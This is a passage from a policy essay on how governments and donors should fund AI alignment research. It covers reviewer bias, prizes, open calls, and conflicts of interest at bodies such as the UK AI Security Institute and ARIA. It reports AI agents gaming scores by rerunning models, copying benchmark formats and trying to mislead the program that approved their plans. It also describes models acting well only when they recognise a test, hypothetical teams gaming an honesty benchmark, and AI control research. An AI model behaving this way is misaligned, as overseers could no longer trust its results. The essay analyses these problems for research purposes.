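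Self-interest doesn't explain this pattern well. If reviewers had wanted to keep out competitors, they should have been especially hard on the closest proposals, or on those that were both close and new, but they weren't. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws. Anyone can understand why a cure would be valuable, but only a specialist would notice that the proposed dose would kill the cells.

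They also found that reviewers penalised high novelty, measured by how many of a proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty helped, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored clearly worse. This result is weaker than the one about closeness, because novelty can't be assigned at random and the analysis covered only proposals from inside the university, about a third of the reviews. The most novel ideas may also have been worse on average. But close and distant reviewers penalised them about equally, so replacing insiders with outsiders would not have helped these proposals.

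### How both studies can be right

Li found that insiders help their own field, while Boudreau and colleagues found that they mark it down. The results probably differ because the reviewers had different tasks. In the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, each reviewer assessed an anonymous proposal alone and had nobody to persuade. On the NIH committees Li studied, reviewers discussed proposals together, so the reviewer closest to the field could find the most faults in a proposal and still make the best case that the work was important.

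Anonymity seems to matter less than the meeting. Gallo (2016) also found that reviewers with more expertise tended to score more harshly, and according to The Scientist's *Tough Crowd*, its reviewers knew who the applicants were. But the reviewers rated their own expertise, and people who rate themselves modestly may also score more generously.

The two studies also measured different errors. Boudreau and colleagues measured how high the scores were, without knowing which proposals deserved to win, while Li measured whether decisions tracked later success. A reviewer who takes a point off every proposal can still rank them correctly.

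Harsh reviewing does damage when it affects only some proposals. Suppose an alignment fund receives two proposals that both deserve a 7. One is about whether a model hides its intentions. It goes to three alignment researchers, who find its weaknesses and give it a 6. The other adapts an existing method for making robots safer. It goes to three general machine learning researchers, who give it a 7. The robot project wins because its reviewers knew less about safety research. Even if every reviewer were honest and competent, grants could go to academics in neighbouring fields, as a critic of NSF funding predicted in 2022.

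### Friends and gatekeepers

Personal ties are more dangerous than intellectual ones. Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, studied national competitions for academic posts in Spain, where a lottery chose the evaluators, so chance determined which candidates knew someone on their committee. Candidates whose committee included their doctoral adviser, a co-author or a colleague were about 50% more likely to succeed. Those who succeeded with such a strong tie had weaker research records than other successful candidates and published less afterwards. With weaker ties, the evidence suggested more that evaluators had useful information about the candidates, since the people promoted did at least as well afterwards as the rest.

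Together with Li's results, this suggests where to draw the line. The NIH kept out co-authors and colleagues but let in reviewers who merely knew and used an applicant's work, and on those terms knowledge slightly outweighed bias. In Spain, where evaluators could judge their own former students, bias won. An alignment fund can copy the NIH's line, although in such a small field many of the people who cite one another have also worked together. (Financial and institutional ties raise further problems.)

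A field's leaders can also influence what gets funded without reviewing proposals. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied areas of biomedical research after 452 eminent scientists died unexpectedly early. The scientists' collaborators published less in those areas, while people who had never worked with them published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

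The stars probably weren't blocking rivals' grants, since few of them were sitting on funding committees or editing major journals when they died. The newcomers seem to have stayed away by choice, perhaps because they expected a poor reception. Fewer of them came in where the star's surviving collaborators held such positions, or where the researchers were a close-knit group. So a fund can't judge whether its insiders are open-minded just by checking that they score outsiders' proposals fairly, because outsiders may not have applied. A call written for outsiders, like the Alignment Project's, helps by encouraging them to apply.

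### Alignment has rival schools

NIH committees cover subjects such as cell signalling, where scientists broadly agree on what they are trying to explain. Alignment researchers disagree about what the problem is and have argued publicly about which work is worth funding.

One dispute is about AI control, the attempt to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. In *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024), Greenblatt and Shlegeris of Redwood Research argue that AI companies should have safeguards that would hold even if a model tried to get round them. Researchers can test such safeguards now by having people or models try to defeat them, without first finding out what a model's goals are. Greenblatt and Shlegeris don't expect control to work on systems far more intelligent than people, but they think it could make somewhat weaker systems safe enough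 to use, including for alignment research.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, objected in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that the most likely disaster involves no sabotage. He expects people to ask early advanced AI systems how to align much more powerful ones, fail to notice that the plausible answers are wrong, and build the more powerful systems. Safeguards against a scheming model would not prevent this, because the errors are unintentional. If Wentworth is right, even a very well-executed control project addresses only a small part of the danger. But refusing to fund it could leave companies without a defence that Greenblatt and Shlegeris believe they will need within a few years.

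Researchers are also split over interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the ways it was supposed to reduce risk and found most of them weak. He doubted that it would catch a deceptive model in time, thought that easier methods could do much of the same work, and argued that too many young researchers were choosing it over neglected subjects. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took the opposite view in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He described the field as in a race with the growing power of the models, and wanted far more people to work on it so that developers could one day examine a model for faults much as a doctor uses a brain scan. Limiting an NSF program to interpretability, as Murphy suggested, would have decided this dispute in interpretability's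 favor before reviewers could consider it.

Both disputes stem from a disagreement about how much anyone can learn from today's systems. Nate Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that most research plans avoid the central difficulty, that an AI system's abilities may suddenly extend to new situations while its good behaviour does not. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had argued a month earlier in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that researchers can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before any system is dangerous. A reviewer who agrees with Soares will see as irrelevant many careful experiments that a reviewer who agrees with Christiano may consider the main way to make progress.

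Li's findings apply only partly to a field like this. She measured the kind of knowledge that lets someone who works on control tell a good control project from a bad one. That knowledge doesn't make the same person a better judge of whether the next million pounds should go to control or to theory. On that question, an insider has much of the bias and little of the extra knowledge. If a fund recruits ten alignment researchers from one school, they will rank that school's projects expertly but will have made up their minds about the other schools before reading the proposals.

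### Choosing among the insiders

A mixed panel of insiders and outsiders is the simplest remedy. It works best if every proposal gets the same mix, say two alignment researchers and one specialist in the proposal's own discipline, so that harsh reviewers aren't concentrated on a few projects. Boudreau and colleagues suggest correcting the scores for each reviewer's severity and distance from the subject. This is reasonable when each reviewer reads 15 randomly chosen proposals. If each reads only five or six, a funder could easily mistake a reviewer who received weak proposals for a harsh one.

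The members of a mixed panel will also influence one another. *Top Researchers on Committees* (2026) studied promotion committees in Italy, whose members were again chosen at random. Committees with better-published members chose candidates who were later cited more, partly because those members got their colleagues to work harder and to care more about impact. But a harsh insider can also make other members harsher. In *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, 369 evaluators at seven universities saw other people's scores after giving their own. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing a critical one than to raise it after seeing a favourable one. If the panel hears an alignment researcher's 4 first, an outsider who gave an 8 may lower it, even if the outsider was right about the economics. Once everyone has submitted a score, the funder should ask the person who gave the highest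 one to speak first.

Drawing reviewers from rival schools deals with the bias more directly, but it fails if the funder averages their scores. Suppose a supporter of control gives a control project 9 and a sceptic gives it 3, while both give a small improvement to a standard safety test 7. The test improvement wins, with an average of 7 against 6, although neither reviewer thinks it is the best use of the money.

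The funder could instead decide how much each approach gets before anyone reads a proposal. A £27 million fund might set aside £5 million for each of four approaches and leave £7 million for projects that fit none of them. Supporters of an approach would rank its proposals, with one sceptic among them to ask awkward questions. An advisory board would be well placed to set the shares and publish them, so that everyone could see which approaches the fund had backed. However, the categories may outlast their usefulness, because researchers will describe their work to fit whichever category has money left and established groups will defend their share. The £7 million is meant for people like the newcomers in the biomedical study, and reviewers from outside all four approaches should have the main say over it.

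Separate scores for relevance and technical quality would make the disagreements easier to understand. On the control project, the supporter might give 10 for relevance and 8 for quality, and the sceptic 0 and 6. They nearly agree about the quality of the research, but their overall scores of 9 and 3 hide this. Separate scores would show the funder that the project is sound and that the remaining question, whether to fund work on control, is about the agenda. To keep doubts about relevance out of the quality score, the funder should ask the sceptic, "If models did try to get round their safeguards, would this experiment show whether the safeguards hold?"

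Reviewers won't keep the two scores entirely separate. Different expectations about the science were a common cause of disagreement in the *TASTE* experiment, and they affect how well designed an experiment looks as well as how important it looks. If two reviewers from different schools gave very different quality scores, the funder would at least know to get a third opinion, ideally from a statistician or another specialist with no position in the dispute.

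All of this takes time from people the field can hardly spare. *Top Researchers on Committees* estimates that serving on a two-year committee in Italy reduced a researcher's output by about 20% of a typical year's publications, and by more for highly productive people in small teams. At that rate, ten alignment researchers would together lose two years' worth of one person's output. A fund can reduce this loss by consulting the rival schools only on proposals they would disagree about.

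## Can success in alignment research be defined in advance?

Reviewers' opinions and schools of thought would matter much less if a fund could measure which projects had worked. But prizes, milestones and precisely written calls for proposals all require someone to define success before the research starts. People can do this well for some alignment problems and hardly at all for others.

### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

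Suppose a funder wants a proof that a piece of software can never send a user's password to a stranger. A researcher can write the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant will reject it if any step doesn't follow. The funder doesn't have to know the researcher or understand the method. It needs an expert only to confirm that the theorem states what the funder wants proved, because a correct proof of the wrong theorem wouldn't show that passwords are safe.

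A funder can check almost as easily whether a known failure has become less common. Language models often agree with a user's mistaken belief, which researchers call sycophancy. A funder can present 1,000 mistaken beliefs to a model before and after training and count how often it agrees. If the rate falls from 50% to 20%, the training changed how the model responds to those beliefs. More testing can show whether the model also agrees less often in other conversations.

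Now suppose the fund wants evidence that a future system, far more capable than today's, will stay honest when it helps to run a company. Researchers can test today's models and argue that the results will carry over, but no program can check that argument. Even once the system exists, a long record of honest answers wouldn't settle the question, because a system that is honest only when people can check its answers would have the same record. This is the difficulty behind the ELK contest.

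In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks like this fuzzy and hard to supervise. They worry more about compelling research with a critical error that nobody notices than about research that visibly fails. If a flawed solution wins a prize, the funder pays and announces success, and developers may then release a system they would otherwise have held back.

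A funder can define its goal less precisely if it rewards the best entry by a fixed date instead of the first to pass a threshold. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' review *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* points out that the funder then risks getting nothing satisfactory. The funder also needs experts to compare the entries, so the award still depends on their opinions.

### How a target gets gamed

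When money depends on a number, people look for the easiest way to change that number. Suppose a government offers £1 million for cutting a model's rate of lying on a public test from 40% to 10%. In each question, a user presses the model to state something that it has called false in a neutral conversation. Three teams enter. After paying the prize, the government tests all three models on its own unpublished conversations, in which the original model also lied 40% of the time.

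| Team | What it did | Lies on the public test | Lies in new conversations | Ordinary questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rewarded honesty in many kinds of conversation | 14% | 16% | 95% |
| B | Trained on conversations written to resemble the test | 5% | 37% | 95% |
| C | Trained the model to decline anything doubtful | 3% | 6% | 40% |

Team A did the most useful research but missed the target. Team B's model has learned what the test looks like, and Team C's model tells fewer lies because it says less overall. Teams B and C didn't necessarily cheat on purpose. Team B may have believed that conversations like those in the test were the best training material.

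The government could have used a hidden test, several different measures and a check on usefulness. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did all of this when they set AI agents to work on such problems. For each public test, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method had closed:

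closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then combined the results with a geometric mean, which for two tests is the square root of their product. If the government had scored its two tests this way, Team A would have closed 0.65 of the gap on one and 0.60 on the other, and Team B 0.875 and 0.075. An ordinary average would be 0.63 for Team A and 0.48 for Team B, but the geometric mean is 0.62 and 0.26. A method that achieves nothing on one test scores zero overall. Team C would still win, with 0.89, unless the government also disqualified models that had become less useful. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

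A team can also win a prize by luck. If a model's score typically varies by three points from one run to the next, a team that submits the same model 20 times can expect its best score to be about 5.6 points above the model's true average. A funder therefore has to limit submissions or retest the winner.

None of these rules fully deals with a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested. But a funder can measure only the awareness that a model shows, and a more capable model might show less.

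### Prizes for ploughs, clocks and cars

Governments have offered prizes for centuries, but researchers have seldom measured what those prizes achieved. Rethink Priorities found only one study that established an effect of inducement prizes on patents. Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that runs such prizes, accepts that systematic evidence on their causal impact "is still emerging".

In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) examined the farm machinery prizes of the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939, which drew 15,032 entries and led to 1,986 awards. The society published its list of prizes a year before each annual show, so Brunt and colleagues could test whether more prizes for one type of machine brought more entries and patents for it. The society might have offered prizes where inventors were already making progress, but this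 was much less of a problem from 1856 to 1872, because the society then rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle.

The prizes clearly attracted effort. Over the century, doubling the prize money for a type of machine attracted roughly 7% more entrants, and each extra medal attracted 12% more. The evidence on invention is weaker. Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents over the full century. In the rotation years, an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents, and doubling the prize money with less than 1% more. Inventors didn't seem to abandon other kinds of machinery to compete, but some may have held back an invention until its year came round, or patented it only because the show would reveal it to rivals.

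Medals worked partly because winners had something to sell. The prize money covered about a third of the price of a single winning machine, but the society's approval was excellent advertising. A medal would do less for a university group with no product to advertise.

The society's judges tested reapers on working farms at harvest time and used a specially invented instrument to measure how hard horses had to pull each plough. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a machine that bound sheaves because no entry worked well enough, and an improved machine won it the next year. In 1878 someone at the society put the cost of the trials at £2,000 a year. Over the century the society paid an average of about £146 per show in cash prizes, at 1871 prices. Judging cost much more than the cash prizes even though binding a sheaf is a far clearer goal than making an AI system honest.

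Other prize-givers seem to have judged less well. Khan (2014), in *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System*, found that nineteenth-century prize awards were largely unpredictable and unrelated to signs of an invention's productivity, such as commercial success. Winners also tended to be wealthier than patent holders. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan examined several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts, which at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors with valuable machines had good reason not to enter. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution (2017), the society eventually called its efforts "futile" and began lobbying for stronger patents. An alignment prize that requires winners to publish could similarly discourage AI companies from entering, because a company may earn more by keeping a useful method secret.

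Britain's famous longitude prize had an unusually clear goal. In 1714 the government offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. A navigator can find longitude by comparing local time with a clock set to the time at home. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so if the clock is wrong by two minutes, the result will be off by half a degree. To stay within that limit on a six-week voyage, the clock had to gain or lose less than three seconds a day.

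Even this goal left room for argument. According to the website History of Information, the method also had to be "practicable". Judges could measure accuracy on a voyage, but deciding whether a clock that one man had spent decades perfecting was practical for a whole navy required judgement. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but received part of the money only in 1773, after a bitter dispute over the conditions.

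Harrison also received money besides the prize. The Board of Longitude, which ran the prize, first paid him £250 in 1737, according to Cambridge Digital Library, and later funded his work on a large scale. In *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, Burton and Nicholas (2017) used new data on inventors of marine clocks to separate the effects of different incentives. They argue that the prize attracted important inventors, progress payments helped them invest in research, and patents encouraged them to disclose what they had found. The evidence for progress payments isn't strong, though. An earlier version of the paper (Nicholas, 2015) reports that the timing of these payments had no systematic effect on entry or patenting.

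The longitude prize is weaker evidence that prizes produce new ideas. The Board already knew that an accurate enough clock would work in principle, so it could state the goal as a number and leave inventors to reach it. Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) argues that prizes are best at promoting refinements rather than revolutions. Many of the Royal Agricultural Society's prizes also rewarded gradual improvements. Alignment researchers have no equally accepted theory of what would keep a powerful system honest, so they can't yet state that goal as a number.

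Modern prizes have more complicated rules. *Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) compares how a $10 million prize for a highly efficient car, the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, worked in practice with what theorists expected. It divides prize design into specifications, incentives, qualification rules and the way organisers make the award. A case study of one prize can't show whether carmakers worked harder or had newer ideas than they otherwise would have, but it does show how much organisers have to decide. A designer could meet a simple fuel target with a car too small and slow for anyone to buy, much as Team C produced an honest model that rarely answers, so the organisers have to add rules about what counts as a car. *A theory of grand innovation prizes* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virág, 2018) starts from the same difficulty, that a sponsor can't easily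 specify every technical feature in advance.

### How much should a call specify?

Funders that pay in advance also have to decide how precisely to describe what they want. The best evidence comes from the US Air Force, which funds small companies to develop new technology. Its conventional calls described a product, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open calls, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

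*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. Three government evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined the score needed to win. Companies just above and just below that score should be about equally good, so if those just above it are distinctly more successful later, the award is probably the reason. The main sample covered 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program.

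Winning an open award raised a company's chance of a later military contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points, of venture capital investment by 12 points, and of a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, although conventional awards were worth about $150,000 and open awards only about $50,000. Conventional awards may have helped companies win more awards from the same program, which the Air Force didn't want.

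The open calls attracted younger companies and more companies from places like Silicon Valley, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Among 507 companies that had applied to a conventional call before trying an open one, Howell and colleagues found that winning an open award raised the chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points. Some conventional calls were also looser than others, judging by how varied the proposals were, and awards from the looser ones led to patents that were more numerous and more original. The estimates are imprecise, and Rathje worked for the Air Force, but all three comparisons favor looser calls.

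An alignment fund can't simply copy the Air Force's open calls. The Air Force buys technology, and many companies offered it products they were already developing for civilian customers. A later contract is a fair sign that the military found the technology useful. An alignment fund usually buys nothing, and a patent or an investment wouldn't show that AI had become safer. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary by Howell and colleagues in Microeconomic Insights, suggests that open calls may particularly suit modular technologies with low barriers to entry and a strong civilian industry. That description fits some experiments on small models but not a theory of how to supervise a superhuman system.

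A completely open call would also attract people who describe their existing research as alignment. A sensible compromise is to specify the problem and leave the method open. For example, a psychologist, a statistician and an interpretability researcher could all apply to a call for ways to tell when a model is lying, but most of them would be excluded by a call for a classifier that reads the middle layers of a model with seven billion parameters.

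An open call shifts work from the people who write the call to the people who review the proposals. In the Air Force's open calls, reviewers had to compare unrelated technologies without a specification. But these calls had many more winners, and companies could win with lower scores, so reviewers mostly had to reject weak proposals, which is what reviewers do best. An alignment fund could make many small awards on a broad question, then give larger ones to the teams that make progress.

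### When AI agents can try hundreds of ideas

If a funder can score results cheaply, it may not need to forecast which proposals will succeed. The clearest example in alignment so far is an experiment Chen and colleagues published in August 2026. They picked ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

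Each agent read earlier research, wrote down a training method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public tests, or benchmarks. The agents shared their results and tried again. They couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also held back one benchmark that the agents didn't know about.

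The leading method outperformed the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, with a few exceptions, to simulated conversations in which an auditing tool tries to provoke bad behaviour. When agents worked with only one benchmark, their gains did not generalise, as happened to Team B.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods. Each had published on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents found a better method for each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

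Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was lopsided. The agents could learn from each score, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of the lead was luck. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either failed to score above zero or damaged the model's other abilities. The researchers might have fixed these problems after seeing one set of results.

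In another part of the experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas, one idea each, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. The starting idea seems to matter little when agents can test and revise it hundreds of times, so a panel that carefully ranked the 30 ideas would have added almost nothing.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. In an earlier experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The agents closed 97% of the remaining performance gap on a chat dataset for about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*.

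For problems like these, a fund could ask applicants for working code instead of a proposal. Three half-hour training runs for each of 800 entries would take 1,200 hours on one chip, or a day on 50 chips. A government might not need applicants, since it could run the agents itself and pay people mainly to design the tests and examine the results.

A government that defined success in advance would still have to watch for gaming. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same model hoping for a luckier score. In ten, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans (some attempts involved more than one of these). Only the reruns ever worked, and none became a winning method. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and people offered government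 money might try harder.

### Problems without a score

None of this shows that agents, or anyone else, can make similar progress on problems that nobody can score. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing each attempted fix would be slow and expensive.

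People can also misjudge research that lacks a clear score. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects in which AI agents did alignment research. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of changes in dense jargon, and researchers who looked through the logs often came away with wrong impressions. The scores the agents were trying to raise often failed to capture the intent of the research question. A funder that paid for higher scores would have paid for the wrong thing, and might not have learned this from the reports.

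The agents' success also depended on people who had decided that sycophancy and deception were worth measuring, written the benchmarks and checked that they worked. A fund that relied on agents for scored problems would therefore need good judgement earlier, when deciding which failures to test for. It could fund proposals to turn a vague worry, such as that a model might mislead its supervisors over several weeks, into something others can measure. Experts would need to review those proposals, because no benchmark measures the quality of other benchmarks.

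A funder can set milestones for how researchers work even when nobody can yet score the work itself. Chen and colleagues made the agents write a short paper describing their method before each training run, and the agents couldn't change it afterwards. A government could ask human researchers to write down, before an experiment, which result would count against their idea, and could pay them for reporting the outcome, as the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund does. A theorist could promise to publish the strongest counterexample found by month six. The funder would still need an expert to judge whether the question had been worth asking.

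## Conflicts of interest and capture in alignment funding

The people best able to judge whether an alignment question is worth asking often advise, fund or compete with the people who want to answer it. A panellist asked to score her former student's proposal has a conflict of interest in that decision, and the fund can ask her to leave the room. Capture occurs when a whole program steadily shifts towards the interests of a group that it funds, oversees or depends on. This can happen even if every panellist behaves properly. For example, if one company supplies a fifth of a fund's budget and nobody ever suggests research that might embarrass it, the company has captured the program.

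AI companies are the most obvious group that could capture a funding program, since they help to pay for research on their own products. A school of alignment research could also capture a program, especially if a large donor supports that school and the government recruits its staff from it. Politicians could do so too, since they control the budget and may prefer findings that suit their policies. Protecting a fund from one of these groups can expose it to another. For example, if a minister removes all the company scientists and alignment researchers from a fund, it loses the people most able to correct his mistakes.

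### Two advisers to the Alignment Project

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) lists Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences among the donors. Eight weeks later, the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* named Bengio as an adviser to the Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences as one of its backers. In February 2026, LawZero was among the Alignment Project's 60 grant winners. LawZero lists Bengio as co-president, scientific director and a member of the board.

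The UK AI Security Institute listed LawZero first among three example projects and named Bengio as its founder. But the UK government press release about the same grants described him as a professor in Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, without mentioning that he helped to run one of the grantees.

Zico Kolter, who sits on the board of OpenAI, has also advised the fund since July 2025. OpenAI became a backer almost seven months later, with £5.6 million, long after the institute had planned to finish its shortlist. The government lists Kolter by his post at Carnegie Mellon University, but his OpenAI seat was public from the start because Transformer mentioned it in its report on the launch.

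The institute has published no evidence that either man helped decide an award, and its plan gave advisers no part in those decisions. It promised to consider conflicts of interest, but it has not published any recusals or the names of the people who made the awards, so outsiders can't confirm that the advisers stayed out.

LawZero probably didn't need the money badly. The largest grants were £1 million (about $1.3 million at the 2025 exchange rate), roughly 4% of LawZero's initial donations. LawZero also reports a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. For a young organisation, the approval of a respected government institute may have mattered more than the grant.

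Recusal would not remove an adviser's influence on the agenda. If an adviser recommends that a call include the kind of AI system his own non-profit is building, he has helped the non-profit before anyone applies. He may also be right that the subject deserves money, and may have founded the non-profit for that reason. He can't recuse himself from advice that affects every application, but the fund could publish what each adviser recommended and ask someone from a rival school of thought to comment on it.

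Another tie involves Geoffrey Irving, whom LawZero lists on its *Team* page and identifies on its *Geoffrey Irving* page as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Neither page describes what he did for LawZero, and he may only have given occasional advice. The institute's alignment team ran the fund that gave LawZero its grant, so the institute should disclose what his role at LawZero was and whether he dealt with the grant application.

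### What company money can influence

OpenAI says its money did not influence selection, but UK AISI's published rules for that round let each funder score applications by its own criteria. Both can be true, because OpenAI could have chosen not to use that right. Neither the statement nor the rules include how UK AISI chose the projects that OpenAI's extra money paid for.

At the average grant of £450,000, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. If the panel had already ranked the shortlist and the institute funded the next projects on it, OpenAI had no influence over which 12 it paid for. If someone chose them after OpenAI joined, the company's preferences could have affected the choice even if it never expressed any. The institute could settle this by publishing the date the panel finished its ranking and confirming that the awards followed that ranking.

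A funder can also influence research after the award. At the webinar in August 2025, an applicant asked whether anyone would have to approve publications, since several funders seemed to be involved. UK AISI replied that restrictions would depend on the funding source and the type of project. It expected standard grant rules to apply generally, with further limits where investors had commercial or sensitive information to protect. It also advised applicants to clarify requirements with the funder before releasing results.

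That answer is probably vague because the coalition was new, but it is a bad one for a researcher who wants to test a backer's safety method. If the method fails, the backer has a reason to delay the paper, and a careful researcher may choose a different subject to avoid the argument. The fund could prevent this with one sentence in every grant agreement saying that no funder can block or delay publication. It could make a narrow exception for dangerous details, such as instructions for defeating a safeguard still in use, and have someone outside the companies decide when the exception applies.

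Companies also control access to the models that researchers need. The non-profit Resolution warns that AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with independent groups that lack strong security, so a panel can approve an excellent experiment that the team then can't run. If each grant winner has to ask for access separately, the company learns who plans to study its weaknesses and can favour friendlier projects. The UK AI Security Institute says it has "priority access to top models", so it may be well placed to negotiate access for all future grant winners before a call opens.

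A company could also withdraw its funding. OpenAI contributed about 21% of the £27 million. A manager who has just announced 60 grants and hopes to announce 60 more may avoid offending a funder of that size, even without any hint from the company. The fund would have no record of this, because the manager would simply never propose a particular question.

### One donor and one school

Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the $20 million that the NSF planned to spend on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and taxpayers provided the rest. The NSF sensibly kept the donor's staff out of decisions on individual awards, but that didn't address the donor's influence on whether the program existed at all. Such influence can be harmless or even welcome, but if a public agency starts only the programs that a donor will help pay for, the donor is setting part of the agency's agenda.

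The same donor connects several other organisations. According to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,557,000 in January 2025 for Timaeus, a group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how training data shapes a model's behaviour. In 2026 researchers from Timaeus and people from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded Resolution. Irving, who would lead it, and two of the other founders came from the institute. Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, was Resolution's only initial funder.

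Resolution says the alignment team had run the Alignment Project, so some of the people who ran Britain's public fund now work for an organisation with a single private donor. They will also give out grants again, because Resolution has a small budget for regranting, or passing money on to other groups. It plans to support alignment research outside Resolution and tools that the whole field uses.

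Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026) explains that he left for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and that he will keep advising the institute. The dates don't suggest that Coefficient Giving's offer affected the Alignment Project. The institute announced its grants in February, and the donor took only six weeks to approve the grant that Resolution announced in July. People who have run a public fund have experience that private funders lack, so their moves can be good for the field.

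Future rounds are more of a concern because the institute expects to run other academic grant programs, and Resolution or its partners might want to apply. Irving would then be advising the institute while leading an organisation with an interest in its decisions. The institute could manage this by publishing what he advises on and keeping him away from the grant programs.

Capture by a school of research is harder to spot than a conflict like this. Irving helped to develop debate as a way of supervising AI, the Alignment Project gave debate a lot of space in its list of questions, and Resolution names debate among its main interests. A researcher who thinks debate is a dead end might be turned down by the public fund and then find that the people deciding on private grants share the fund's outlook. This could happen even if Irving's colleagues judged every proposal honestly, because they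 would find the critic's work less promising.

The evidence doesn't show that this has happened. The 60 winning projects cover a wide range of subjects, and Resolution plans to give its research directors substantial freedom over what their groups study. Its founders also think that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches. They stayed independent partly so they could speak out if they found alignment was very difficult. A strong school outside the companies can therefore protect the field from capture by them. It would protect the field better if it had several donors who disagreed with one another.

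Donors may soon be difficult to distinguish from companies. Resolution predicts a great deal of new philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares loses money if research frightens the company's customers, even though the donor doesn't speak for the company. A public fund that restricts company money should therefore ask its philanthropic partners where their wealth is invested.

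### ARIA's board and advisers

ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) lists several board members and advisers who hold posts at technology companies. The board includes Max Jaderberg, chief AI officer of Isomorphic Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Nick McKeown, a senior fellow at the chip-maker Intel. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is one of eight external advisers. Matt Clifford, who resigned as chair in September 2026 over a role at Anthropic, had earlier advised the prime minister on AI.

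ARIA's board agrees its strategy and appetite for risk, while the agency's directors and executives choose the projects. Dalrymple's account of ARIA's decision to cancel its £18 million competition mentions only the agency's staff.

Still, the cancellation left ARIA's program more dependent on AI companies' products. An agency with different advisers might have been more willing to decide that Britain needed its own team. There is no sign that anyone on the board pushed for the decision, and people who work at AI companies may simply be better at forecasting what AI will do. But a shared outlook can affect a decision without any pressure, so if ARIA seeks an outside opinion before its next cancellation, it should ask someone with no stake in commercial AI.

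ARIA requires its board members to declare any personal or business interests that might influence their judgement, or appear to, and publishes the declared interests on its website. The most complete remedy for a conflict is to give up one of the two posts, as Clifford did by leaving. This works well for a chair, whom the government can replace, but a small field can't lose many of its specialist reviewers this way.

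### Political control

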